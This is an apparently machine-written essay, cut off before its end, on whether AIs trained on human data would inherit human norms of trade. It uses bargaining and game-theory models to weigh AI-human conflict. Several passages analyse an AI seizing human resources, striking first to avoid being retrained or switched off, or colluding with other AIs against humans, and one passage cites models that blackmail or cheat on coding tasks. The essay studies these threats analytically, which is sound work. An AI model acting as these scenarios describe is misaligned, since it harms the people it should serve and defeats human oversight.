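# Whether AI systems that learn from humans would inherit human norms of trade and cooperation

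## What is the argument that AIs would learn to trade from us?

The inheritance argument is that AIs trained on human data will acquire human dispositions to trade, keep agreements and compromise. It is part of a wider dispute about whether very capable AIs would leave people alive and in possession of their property. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think they would not, because they expect training to produce AIs that have strange goals and take whatever those goals require. The economist Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, are among those who disagree. Both have argued that AIs that come out of human culture will keep some of it, including its markets and laws.

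Suppose an AI system runs a business with little supervision, and the business needs a lot of electricity. A small town nearby owns a dam. The AI can buy the power at a price the town will accept, or it can turn to predation, which means getting what another party has by force, theft or fraud. For example, it might forge the title to the dam or break into the control system. An AI that tried this today would run a serious risk that someone would notice and switch it off. It is harder to say whether a later AI, capable enough to get away with predation, would still buy the power.

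Hanson and Barnett think AIs would probably trade with us. Part of their reasoning is the inheritance argument, that an AI that learned its conduct from people would be in the habit of paying. They also make a separate incentive argument, that paying would still be the better deal for the AI. This could be true even of an AI that had learned nothing from us.

### Where human conduct enters training

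An AI can inherit only what its training contains, so it matters how developers make these systems. They begin with pretraining. The model, a very large network of adjustable numbers, reads mostly human-written text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the word which actually came next becomes a little more probable. Over a text of words x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

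L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model finds the text unsurprising. Nothing in this formula refers to good conduct. A model lowers L by predicting the honest grocer well, and it lowers L just as much by predicting the swindler well. The result, a base model, can continue a sales contract and can equally continue a ransom note.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Human conduct still influences the model here, but in a more limited way, because developers pick the examples and other models may have written many of them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries things, and training makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. The reward reflects human judgements about conduct if human raters give it, but it contains no human example if it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a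 program passes its tests or a trading account ends the day in profit. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system's partners or opponents are copies or variants of itself, and it can run without any human involvement.

So AIs learn from most of the human material at the start of training, and are trained to succeed later. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* makes the same distinction. The paper argues that pure imitators pose little danger, but notes that developers train reinforcement learning agents to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

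### Norms, dispositions and three games

A norm is a shared rule of conduct, such as paying for what you take from a shop, that people follow partly for its own sake and enforce on others. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, as distinct from knowing that others act that way. A confidence trickster, for example, has the knowledge without the disposition. He has to understand promising and paying better than most honest people do, because his living depends on predicting when others will trust him, but he doesn't feel bound to do either. Current models plainly have a good deal of the trickster's knowledge, but the inheritance argument requires them to have the disposition as well.

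Economists look for that part using mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who care only about their own score end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

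In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, with another. If the other player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept a single dollar, and a proposer who knows this should offer no more. People tend to offer much more than that, and to reject offers they find insulting.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Players choose how much to pay into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pool doubles. Each dollar a player pays in returns only 50 cents to that player, so each gains by letting others pay. If everyone pays in everything, each ends up with $20. If one player pays nothing and the other three pay in everything, the free-rider ends up with $25 and the others with $15 each.

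Each game tests something the town with the dam would like to know about its customer: whether it keeps a bargain when it could gain by cheating, whether it leaves the other side a decent share, and whether it contributes to things everybody uses, such as courts. But none of the games lets a player seize the other's winnings, so a model could behave well in all three and we still wouldn't know whether it would seize the dam instead of trading.

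### Hanson's version

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, before he turned to economics, and has long written about robots and property. His early arguments are mostly about law and trade rather than whether AIs would inherit human norms. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he argues that we should choose our robots as we would choose a foreign country to retire to. You would want low prices and safety from theft, and would not much care how the locals answer a survey about their values. If robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, "then you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says strangers need only be enough like us to use trade, contract, law and treaties.

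In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) discusses a case closer to inheritance, that of brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. An emulation would get its norms from the person it copies. Hanson finds it reasonable to hope that emulations would leave a retired humanity in peace, just as we rarely kill our retirees and take their things. He is more guarded about ordinary robots. If they differ enough from humans in cost and ability, he thinks, quite different social arrangements may be more efficient.

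By 2023, when he wrote *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* for Quillette, Hanson counted ordinary AIs among our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for behaviour, and holds that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that because we want AIs to interact with us and share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value eleven of our features, including music, markets, law and democracy. AIs that help build better AIs will then tend to pass these features on.

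Hanson makes this argument briefly in a short essay and offers no experiment to support it. He says AIs acquire these tendencies because their makers want products that fit into human life, and he does not appeal to the prediction of human text. His reason for expecting the tendencies holds for as long as makers keep selecting for that fit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who reconstructs Hanson's case in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, thinks Hanson moves too quickly from fitting in to sharing values. Developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but this does not show that the AIs will have values relevantly like ours, since an undercover agent can also fit in without sharing the values of the people around him.

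In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He doubts their claim that a mind's training barely predicts what it will want later, and he suggests that people may have a long time to react to what AIs do and reward the conduct they like. He also thinks the book's reasoning proves too much, since it would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. These arguments support the fairly modest claim that training predicts something about what an AI will want, which is well short of showing that an AI would pay for resources such as electricity.

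Hanson's later post *AI is Acceleration* is even less reassuring. He repeats that AIs will inherit many features from us, but adds that descendants have always changed their priorities, norms and values, and have always eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with living ancestors. He says we should expect AIs to do both. He also predicts that once AIs can do almost all human work, human wages will fall below what a human can live on. People would then depend on what they own, while living alongside stronger AIs whose priorities have changed.

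### Barnett's version

In the fuller version of the argument, Barnett imagines a society in which AIs own property and sell their labour, while people live on their capital and on legal privileges such as welfare payments. The AIs respect these holdings partly for cultural reasons. They inherit our norms, legal traditions and social conventions, so expropriating humans would be unpopular, as expropriating the elderly is now, even though the elderly could hardly resist either. Barnett allows that some cultural assimilation may be necessary for AIs to treat people reasonably well. The AIs also have pragmatic reasons. Theft from humans would undermine the rule of law, which AIs would also need to make long-term plans. Each generation of AIs will itself become obsolete, so it has reason not to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete.

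Barnett argues for each half separately elsewhere. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he makes only the pragmatic argument, which doesn't depend on inherited norms. He takes the stock example of an alien mind, an AI that values nothing except the number of paperclips in the world, and gives it roughly human abilities. Theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and then it would make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it does better by taking a job and buying paperclips. Barnett grants that the argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, but he considers such AIs rare. The assumption of roughly human abilities seems the more worrying restriction, because the dam is a puzzle only when the AI's abilities are greater than that.

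*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends the cultural half of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of an AI to natural selection, which left humans with a taste for ice cream that would have been very hard to predict. The paper replies that selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the algorithm used to train a network, directly adjusts all of the network's numbers, which makes it more like learning in a brain. What people learn is often easy to predict. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

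If this is right, however, it applies to training in general, so a model that goes on to spend months earning reward for winning negotiations should come to care about winning negotiations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of models that blackmail people or cheat on coding tasks, and Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is distinctly human and also rare. But if it is distinctly human, models would inherit a tendency to blackmail along with norms of trade. Barnett has also debated at length with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes whether human text instils motives at all.

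*What if AI didn't want to destroy us* (2026), an essay in the Italian daily *Il Foglio*, restates the argument through Adam Smith. Smith held that people learn right conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would judge them, and that they form this spectator from the judgements they have encountered. The essay suggests that language models learn morality in much the same way, first from a vast number of human cases and then from human approval. It concedes that training on recorded approval teaches a system to win praise, but does not by itself teach it to deserve praise. It replies that people, in Smith's account, also start by wanting praise, and outgrow this once they have made the judgement of others their own. Perhaps models do the same. If they do not, they would pay what they owe only when someone is watching.

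### The four premises

All of these versions need something like the following to be true:

1. The human record favours trade over predation.
2. Training on that record passes on the disposition to trade, and not only the knowledge that people trade.
3. Later training leaves the disposition in place.
4. The disposition extends to parties much weaker than the AI.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A reader who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones above it, should put the chance that all four are true at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% figure is arbitrary, but it shows that four premises can each be likely and still probably not all be true.

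A language model learns from what people have written rather than from what they have done. Few people record that they paid for their groceries, while many have written about wars. So even if trade dominates human life, it may not dominate human writing to the same degree.

Like the confidence trickster, a model could know human norms without being disposed to follow them. The child in the lending example learns from parents and neighbours who scold and approve, while a base model is trained only on text about scolding. The model may acquire the child's aversion, or only the ability to describe it very well.

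Later training could weaken the inherited norms if reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of how the model gets them. Developers can also deliberately reward cooperation, and they may well succeed. But the AI would then cooperate mostly because its developers chose to train it that way, rather than because it inherited human norms, and they would have to make that choice again for every new model.

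Humans treat some weak groups better than others. Comparing humans to retirees helps Hanson and Barnett's argument, since nearly everyone has parents and expects to grow old. Wild animals are a less favorable comparison, and Hanson remarks in *Prefer Law To Values* that they do not obey laws, that it is hard to form productive relations with them, and that we do not like them much despite our lip service. An AI that inherited our norms faithfully would inherit that attitude too, and would have to decide whether to treat us more like retirees or more like wild animals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a web page that accompanies their book, that AIs could coordinate with each other and leave humans out.

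### What changes when the incentives change

The incentive argument, that AIs will trade because they gain more from trade than from war, does not depend on any of the four premises. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein present the scholarly version in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small, repeated, profitable deals, and peace would become the best strategy for both. They also list ways in which catastrophic conflict could still arise.

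In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi goes further and denies that respect for property is innate, citing hunter-gatherer bands that more or less forced successful hunters to hand over their meat. He asks why the other forty-nine American states do not expropriate Alaska, whose non-federal wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would easily win a war. The main reason, he thinks, is that everyone else would stop trusting in property, and the economy would collapse. An AI with no fondness for us could therefore still have reason to leave our property alone. Assadi says it would not if a single AI outgrew everyone else, if AIs coordinated so well that they could rob humans without coming to fear one another, or if they settled on property rights for AIs only.

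Let T be what the AI gains by buying the town's electricity, and P what it expects to gain by taking the dam, after allowing for the risk of failure and punishment. An AI without norms buys when T is at least P. An AI that has inherited a norm against theft subtracts a further amount c from P because it disvalues theft itself, so it buys when T is at least P − c. The inheritance argument claims that c is above zero, that the norm survives training, and that it applies when the victim is human.

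Suppose buying is worth 10 and taking is worth 8. Both AIs buy, so the town learns nothing about c by watching them. Then circumstances change and taking is worth 14. The AI without norms takes the dam. An AI with a c of 6 values the theft at 8 and still buys, but one with a c of 3 values it at 11 and takes the dam. A norm therefore prevents theft only if it is strong enough, and good behaviour when taking is worth less than buying is poor evidence that an AI has the norm or that the norm is strong.

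AI may make conquest more profitable relative to trade. *AGI and war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that most of the value of production now goes to people. People are hard to steal and hard to control, and a conqueror who kills them destroys most of what was worth having. If AI could do their work, a dam would be worth as much without the nearby town, and the townspeople would have less to sell.

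The inheritance argument matters most at that point, because it is supposed to hold when the incentives no longer do. Inherited norms might also strengthen those incentives. People enforce norms on others, and if most AIs had inherited a norm against theft and enforced it too, they would punish the AIs that had not, which would lower P for every would-be thief. That would protect the town only if the punishing AIs considered robbing a human to be theft.

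## When does trade beat war for parties that care only about themselves?

An AI with no norm against theft still has a reason to make a deal, because fighting destroys some of what both sides want. Political scientists have built a standard account of war on this fact, with the best-known statement given by James Fearon in 1995. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this account to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity and have different goals. Goldstein assumes that both sides pursue their goals rationally, so inherited norms play no part.

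### The price of fighting

Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resource, and the winner takes the rest. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Neither will accept a peaceful share smaller than it expects from fighting, so A's share must be at least p(1 − d) and at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The bargaining range, which is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, lies between these two figures. Its width is d, the share the war would destroy.

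If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the resource, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of it from fighting. Even if neither is kind or honest, both would then rather accept any division that gives one side between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight.

Now suppose A has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of what is at stake. A expects about 0.97 from fighting, and B expects about 0.01. A bargaining range still exists, so the model still predicts peace, but B keeps only about 1% to 3%. If A is the AI and B is the town with the dam, the town signs away nearly everything because it would otherwise lose it by force, and few people would call that trade.

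Present ownership protects the weaker side only until the stronger side could do better by fighting. If A holds 0.5 and expects 0.4 from fighting, B can ignore its threats, but B can't ignore them if A holds 0.1 and comes to expect 0.97. Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than us. He compares that case to people stepping on ant-hills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict.

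### Why sides that would gain from peace still fight

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and war again destroys a fifth of the prize. A will accept no less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B expects to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by fighting, so it offers A at most 0.52, and they fight. In general, no deal is possible once A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys less, a smaller misjudgement is enough to start it. The threshold is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the prize, but only about 2 points when it destroys 2%.

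Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Benchmark scores don't show how likely an AI is to win, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides have a reason to bluff. Many people also think of AIs as tools that could never oppose them, and would put the human chance of victory close to 1. In Goldstein's model, the danger is that the two sides read the same evidence differently. Uncertainty is harmless if both are equally unsure and settle on the same odds. One of his remedies is to build AIs that analyse information much as people do, which suggests that learning from humans might help to keep the peace even if an AI inherited none of our norms.

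Two sides can fail to make a deal they both prefer to war because one cannot trust the other to keep it later. This is called a commitment problem, and better information does not solve it. It is usually caused by a shift in power. Suppose humans and an AI divide a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both pots minus the 20% that war destroys, or 1.6. The AI has a 0.2 chance of winning a war this year and would have a 0.9 chance next year.

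Humans expect 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 from fighting now. If they wait, the most the AI can give them this year is the entire first pot, worth 1. Next year they would expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from war, so an AI that bargains hard will give them only 0.08. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, so they attack.

The humans start this war, which leaves the AI with an expected 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. Peace would have given it 0.92, even after it gave humans the entire first pot. The AI would be willing to promise humans 0.30 of next year's pot too, which would bring their total to 1.30 and keep the peace if they believed the promise. But everyone knows in advance that next year the AI could break the promise and hold them to 0.08. If the AI minded breaking its word by more than the 0.22 it would gain, it would keep the promise. Humans would also have to know this before they decided whether to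 attack.

Smaller shifts in power are easier to manage. If the AI's chance next year rose only to 0.65, humans could get 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 1.28 by waiting, as much as from war. Goldstein likewise thinks sudden jumps in AI capability would be more dangerous than steady growth, and he proposes capping the growth. But some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so the two sides may find it hard to compromise on either.

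### When the next deal keeps this one honest

Selfish parties who expect to meet again can sometimes keep their promises without a court to enforce them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. If the same two players meet indefinitely, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

Call the weight a player puts on the next round w. It reflects both patience and the chance that a next round will happen. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

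3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cheating gains 2 points today and costs 2 points in every round afterwards, so a player who counts the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because mutual defection for ever is also stable. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Most importantly, repetition supports cooperation only if the victim of a defection can retaliate. It gives an AI no reason to hold back if seizing the dam would leave the town helpless.

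### Salib and Goldstein's case for contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and capable AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma over whether to launch this kind of final attack. AIs are property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will retrain it or switch it off, and the police and courts would back it. An AI able to resist would expect this and do best to strike first, as hard as possible. Humans who foresaw that would do the same. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

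Threatening the AI with punishment achieves little here, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to switch AIs off is not much better, because humans would give something up by keeping it and would always be tempted to withdraw it. A contract not to attack each other would not work either, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

They could, however, sign small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. Without courts, every such sale is a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying. If the seller can sue, the buyer's payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 2 in the paper's numbers, while an honest trade still yields 3. Both sides then trade, and can do so repeatedly. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have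 brought.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asks why trade needs law at all, since going to court often costs more than the goods are worth and sellers mostly behave because they care about their reputation. Salib replies that reputation works best in small groups of people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that in a large economy it depends on law more than people notice. Today an AI's owner could lawfully empty the AI's wallet after every sale, however good the AI's reputation with its customers.

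A more serious problem with the figure of 1,667 rounds is that it counts a payoff in the last round as much as one today. *AI Rights for Human Safety* says in a footnote that discounting would in general only mean more rounds. But with discounting, the total payoff from trade can never exceed 3/(1 − w), however many rounds there are, and this is above 5,000 only if w is greater than 0.9994. If a round is a day, that condition is not very demanding, since the parties could discount the future by almost 20% a year. If a round is a year, they could discount it by no more than 0.06% a year, and any larger yearly chance that trade will end would make attack the better choice. So whether trade beats attack depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year compared with what an attacker could seize. The paper's payoffs are illustrative and cannot settle this.

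Suspicion can also lead to war when trade is worth more than attack. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with contracts. Suppose lasting trade is worth 5,100 to an AI, while attacking is worth 5,000 if humans trade and 1,000 if they attack too. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that humans will attack, trading is worth 0.9 × 5,100 = 4,590 and attacking is worth 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 4,600. It attacks, although both sides would have preferred peace. If trade were worth 10,000, the AI would keep trading unless it put the chance of a human attack above five in six. Salib and Goldstein think the real gains from trade would be very large. They also want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because that would give AIs some evidence that humans mean to keep the bargain.

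Rights could bring back the problem of shifting power, since an AI that can own property can save up and buy more capability. *AI Rights for Human Safety* therefore proposes attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. It also suggests ways to reduce what AIs could expect to gain from war. In the bargaining model, an off-switch that worked only some of the time would still lower the AI's chance of victory, and a system that crippled the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked would raise the share that war destroys.

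### Would AIs go on buying human work?

Contracts prevent war between humans and AIs only while humans have something to sell. Humans own land and mines, but they can sell each only once, so trade will last only if AIs still have a use for human labour.

Salib and Goldstein, following the economist Noah Smith, think AI systems might want to trade with people even after they are better than people at every task. For example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant who charges $300 an hour would need a full hour. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant is slower at tax returns but gives up less by doing them, which economists call comparative advantage. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers,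 because steering a repair robot would use computing time it could spend finding primes.

An obvious objection is that the lawyer has only so many hours in a day, while an AI can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that copies need chips and electricity, so something will still be scarce. If chips are scarce, humans are useful because they can work without them. If energy is scarce, humans are at risk, because they need energy too and the AI would use less of it to do the same job. In that case, they write, the AI would have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips instead.

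Even then, comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can do a worker's job with chips and power that rent for 50 cents an hour, no employer will pay the worker more than 50 cents for the same output. AIs would also have strong reasons to build more chips, which would tend to lower the rent. The best reply is that demand for chips could grow as fast as supply. An AI that always has another valuable use for a chip, such as searching for more primes, will keep the rent high, and with it the wage it is willing to pay a human. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

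A bigger problem is that comparative advantage shows only that two parties do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, and a party strong enough to steal has another option. Suppose a worker's labour earns the AI 10 a day, while the land and energy that keep him alive would earn it 30 a day if it used them to run machines. The AI would then gain 20 a day more by replacing the worker than by trading with him. It would still have to weigh that gain against its losses in a fight, and Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI could ignore those losses. That may be right, but it means that the gains from trade don't protect the worker by themselves, and his safety also depends on the AI expecting large losses in a fight.

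### An AI that leaves something to take next year

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that loses nothing by fighting. The AI makes paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants zinc that humans own. Thompson begins with humans in a strong position and removes their advantages one at a time.

The AI buys its zinc as long as humans can punish theft and are better off punishing it than putting up with it. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people will move to a rival's territory and produce their zinc there, so it takes a little at a time. Without rivals, the AI could take everything, but people with nothing to gain from their work would produce less, so a patient AI taxes them instead, as a self-interested dictator would. Finally, Thompson supposes that the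 AI will get only one chance to steal. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. He adapts this last case from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson concludes that full predation happens only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This is a useful correction to the idea that a powerful AI with bad goals must take everything immediately. But while patience may save people from ruin, it doesn't save them from predation when the AI has rivals or when it rules alone. In both cases the AI never buys anything, because taking some of the zinc always beats paying for it. Thompson calls the tax a kind of theft, and he accepts that the model also describes a slave-owner who feeds and educates his slaves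 because they then produce more.

The payment in advance is closer to real trade, but it assumes that the AI cannot force anyone to work. An AI that can take whatever exists could presumably also threaten people who refuse to produce.

In this model, human output must also be worth waiting for. Suppose the AI gets 5 by taking everything now, 3 a year by taxing, and 1 a year from the ruined economy after a seizure. It taxes if it weights next year at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 as much as this year, the same threshold as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If machines could replace people cheaply, so that the AI got 2.5 a year after the seizure instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If machines brought in 3 a year, no amount of patience would be enough to make the AI choose taxing. Thompson expects a digital mind to be very patient, since it need never die. Patience favors taxing while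 people remain the best source of zinc, but it would also make the AI more willing to spend years building the machines that replace them.

### Property rights for people who no longer work

*The case for AI property rights* does not rely on human labour having any value. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which Barnett co-founded, supposes that humans may end up living entirely on rents and dividends. AIs would own property under the same law, so the fear of economic collapse that he thinks protects Alaska would also protect humans.

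Suppose AIs own 80% of all wealth and humans own 20%. Taking the human share would raise the AIs' holdings from 80% to 100%, but they would gain nothing if the resulting fear and disruption destroyed a fifth of all wealth. Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing factories and grain between 1918 and 1921, as a historical warning. He says industrial output fell by 80% in that period, a loss more than large enough to deter the AIs. But a civil war was also under way, and the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who produced the goods. AIs that robbed only idle humans might lose far less.

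In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan raises the objection that AIs could confiscate property only from owners who do nothing useful, so an AI that was still working would have no cause for alarm. Assadi answers, much as Barnett does, that newer models will one day make that AI useless too, and that a rule that the useless lose their property "is not good for anyone who's planning to retire". He also asks why, if constant upgrades could keep AIs useful, humans couldn't be upgraded as well. Filan suspects that AIs would be easier to improve, since engineers can inspect their networks and record what went into their training.

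Assadi's answer seems right for an AI that expects to fall behind and will still care about its own property after that happens. It is less convincing for an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If its successor also wants paperclips, the old AI can hand over everything it owns and retire without losing anything it cares about.

Growing inequality between humans and AIs might make humans a little safer. If humans owned only 1% of all wealth, AIs could gain very little by robbing them, and even a small loss of confidence would outweigh that gain. But this depends on human property being interchangeable with other wealth. If AIs particularly wanted the land and rivers that people occupy, even a small share of total wealth could be worth a great deal to them.

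*The case for AI property rights* acknowledges that its argument depends on a slow transition, in which AIs join the economy while they still need people and come to rely on its laws. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5–10%, mainly because he expected a shortage of chips and fresh data to hold it back. His most plausible example of a stronger group profiting by taking everything is colonial Tasmania, where the two societies met suddenly and shared no legal system. He also argues that property rights would encourage developers to make AIs trustworthy. An AI with a right to its wages could refuse to repay the cost of its training, so companies would want to build AIs disposed to repay it voluntarily. This implies that incentives alone might not get the companies their money back.

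### Where the incentives run out

Self-interest stops protecting the weaker side when three conditions all hold: the stronger side can win with almost no losses, it can get more from the land and energy people live on if those people are gone, and no other powerful party would see the robbery as a threat to itself. These conditions are not independent. An AI that became much more capable would probably find humans easier to defeat and to replace. It might also need less help from other AIs, and so care less about what they thought of it.

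Suppose humans still own 30% of everything at that point, and an AI that owns the other 70% has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 2% of everything. The AI can expect to end up with about 97% if it fights, so if it cares only about itself, it will demand most of what humans have left. If it instead considered robbing people as bad as losing 30% of everything, it would value the war at only 67%, which is less than the 70% it already has, and it would leave the humans' share alone.

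## Does the human record show trade winning over war?

An AI could learn a strong aversion to robbery from people only if people have one themselves. Barnett finds the record encouraging, and has argued that people who want something from others usually compromise or trade for it rather than go to war. In an online discussion, a critic objected that, as far as they remembered, only 8% of the last 3,500 years had been entirely free of war. Barnett replied that both claims could be true, because most dealings between people can be peaceful even in a year with a war.

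Barnett is right about this, because a year counts as free of war only if nobody is fighting anywhere. Suppose the world contained 100 pairs of rival states, and each pair fought in one year out of 40, independently of the others. Each pair would be at peace 97.5% of the time, but the whole world would be at peace in only about 8% of years (0.975¹⁰⁰).

Barnett's own measure has the opposite weakness. People buy things far more often than they conquer provinces, so a count of dealings would favor trade even in a very violent world. A Roman landowner could have paid for his bread every day and still have owned an estate full of slaves captured in war. Residents of the town with the dam would instead want to know how often people who could easily have seized something have paid for it anyway.

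### Where the 8% comes from

The claim that only 8% of recorded history has been free of war seems to have no basis. In *The Lessons of History*, Will and Ariel Durant wrote that only 268 of the last 3,421 years (7.8%) had seen no war, but they gave no source. The journalist Chris Hedges later rounded this to "just 8 percent of recorded history" in a book that defines a war as a conflict that has killed more than 1,000 people.

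The political scientist Barry O'Neill (2014), in *Policy folklists and evolutionary theory*, looked for the origin of the number. The Durants can't have worked it out, because General Douglas MacArthur had already used it in a speech in 1935. The Guinness Book of World Records credited a Swiss scholar named Jean-Jacques Babel, but the only Jean-Jacques Babel O'Neill could find in library catalogues was a physiologist. Two Dutch researchers had traced the figure to a tract published in Paris in 1864. Its author modelled society on Benjamin Franklin's ideas about electricity, with wars as the negative pole and treaties as the positive one. O'Neill concludes that the author made the number up. He doubts that anyone could calculate a real one, since no records cover the whole period and nobody can say whether, for example, the Viking raids on Ireland were a war.

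Better evidence is more favourable to Barnett. The sociologist Michael Mann draws on a study of wars from the Roman Republic to the present in *Wars, Rulers, Rationality* (2023). He finds that years of peace have far outnumbered years of war everywhere, and that states have settled most of their conflicts by negotiation or kept complaining about each other without going to war. He sees no long-term trend towards more or less war once civil wars are included.

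Researchers still dispute whether the decades since the Second World War are an exception. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a database of all conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that new ones began much less often after 1950. But the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, who analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, thinks wars are too rare for the data to settle the matter easily, as Nautilus reported in *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*.

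Barnett's critic also argued that the present peace depends on international law and on skilled labour being expensive, and that advanced AI would make labour cheap. Barnett questioned both points. He suggested that easier long-distance trade and communication are a big reason for the peace, and he expects both to keep getting easier. Economists have tested a similar claim.

### Does trade prevent war?

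The idea goes back at least to Montesquieu, who wrote in the eighteenth century that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", because two nations that trade come to depend on each other. He also held that commerce makes people's manners gentler. An AI could inherit these gentler manners from humans, while dependence would give even a selfish AI a reason for peace. But Montesquieu had doubts about commerce's effect on manners, complaining that in countries devoted to it, people do even the smallest kindnesses for money.

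The best-known modern version is political scientist Erik Gartzke's "capitalist peace." In 2007 he published an analysis of military disputes between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. Researchers had long known that democracies rarely fight each other. Gartzke argued that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests explained this peace, and that democracy added little once he took them into account.

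*Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether market openness could explain away the link between democracy and peace. It could do so only if it were sufficiently more common among pairs of democracies and sufficiently tied to peace itself. The paper checks this decade by decade and finds that the market measures meet these conditions in only one case, financial openness in the 1980s under one of the definitions of democracy. This counts against the claim that markets can replace democracy as the explanation, though markets might still help to keep the peace alongside it.

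Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, separate two kinds of trade that other studies had tended to treat as one. In their bargaining model, heavy trade between two neighbours gives both more reason to settle, because war would destroy that trade. Heavy trade with the rest of the world weakens that incentive, because each country could replace much of what it would lose.

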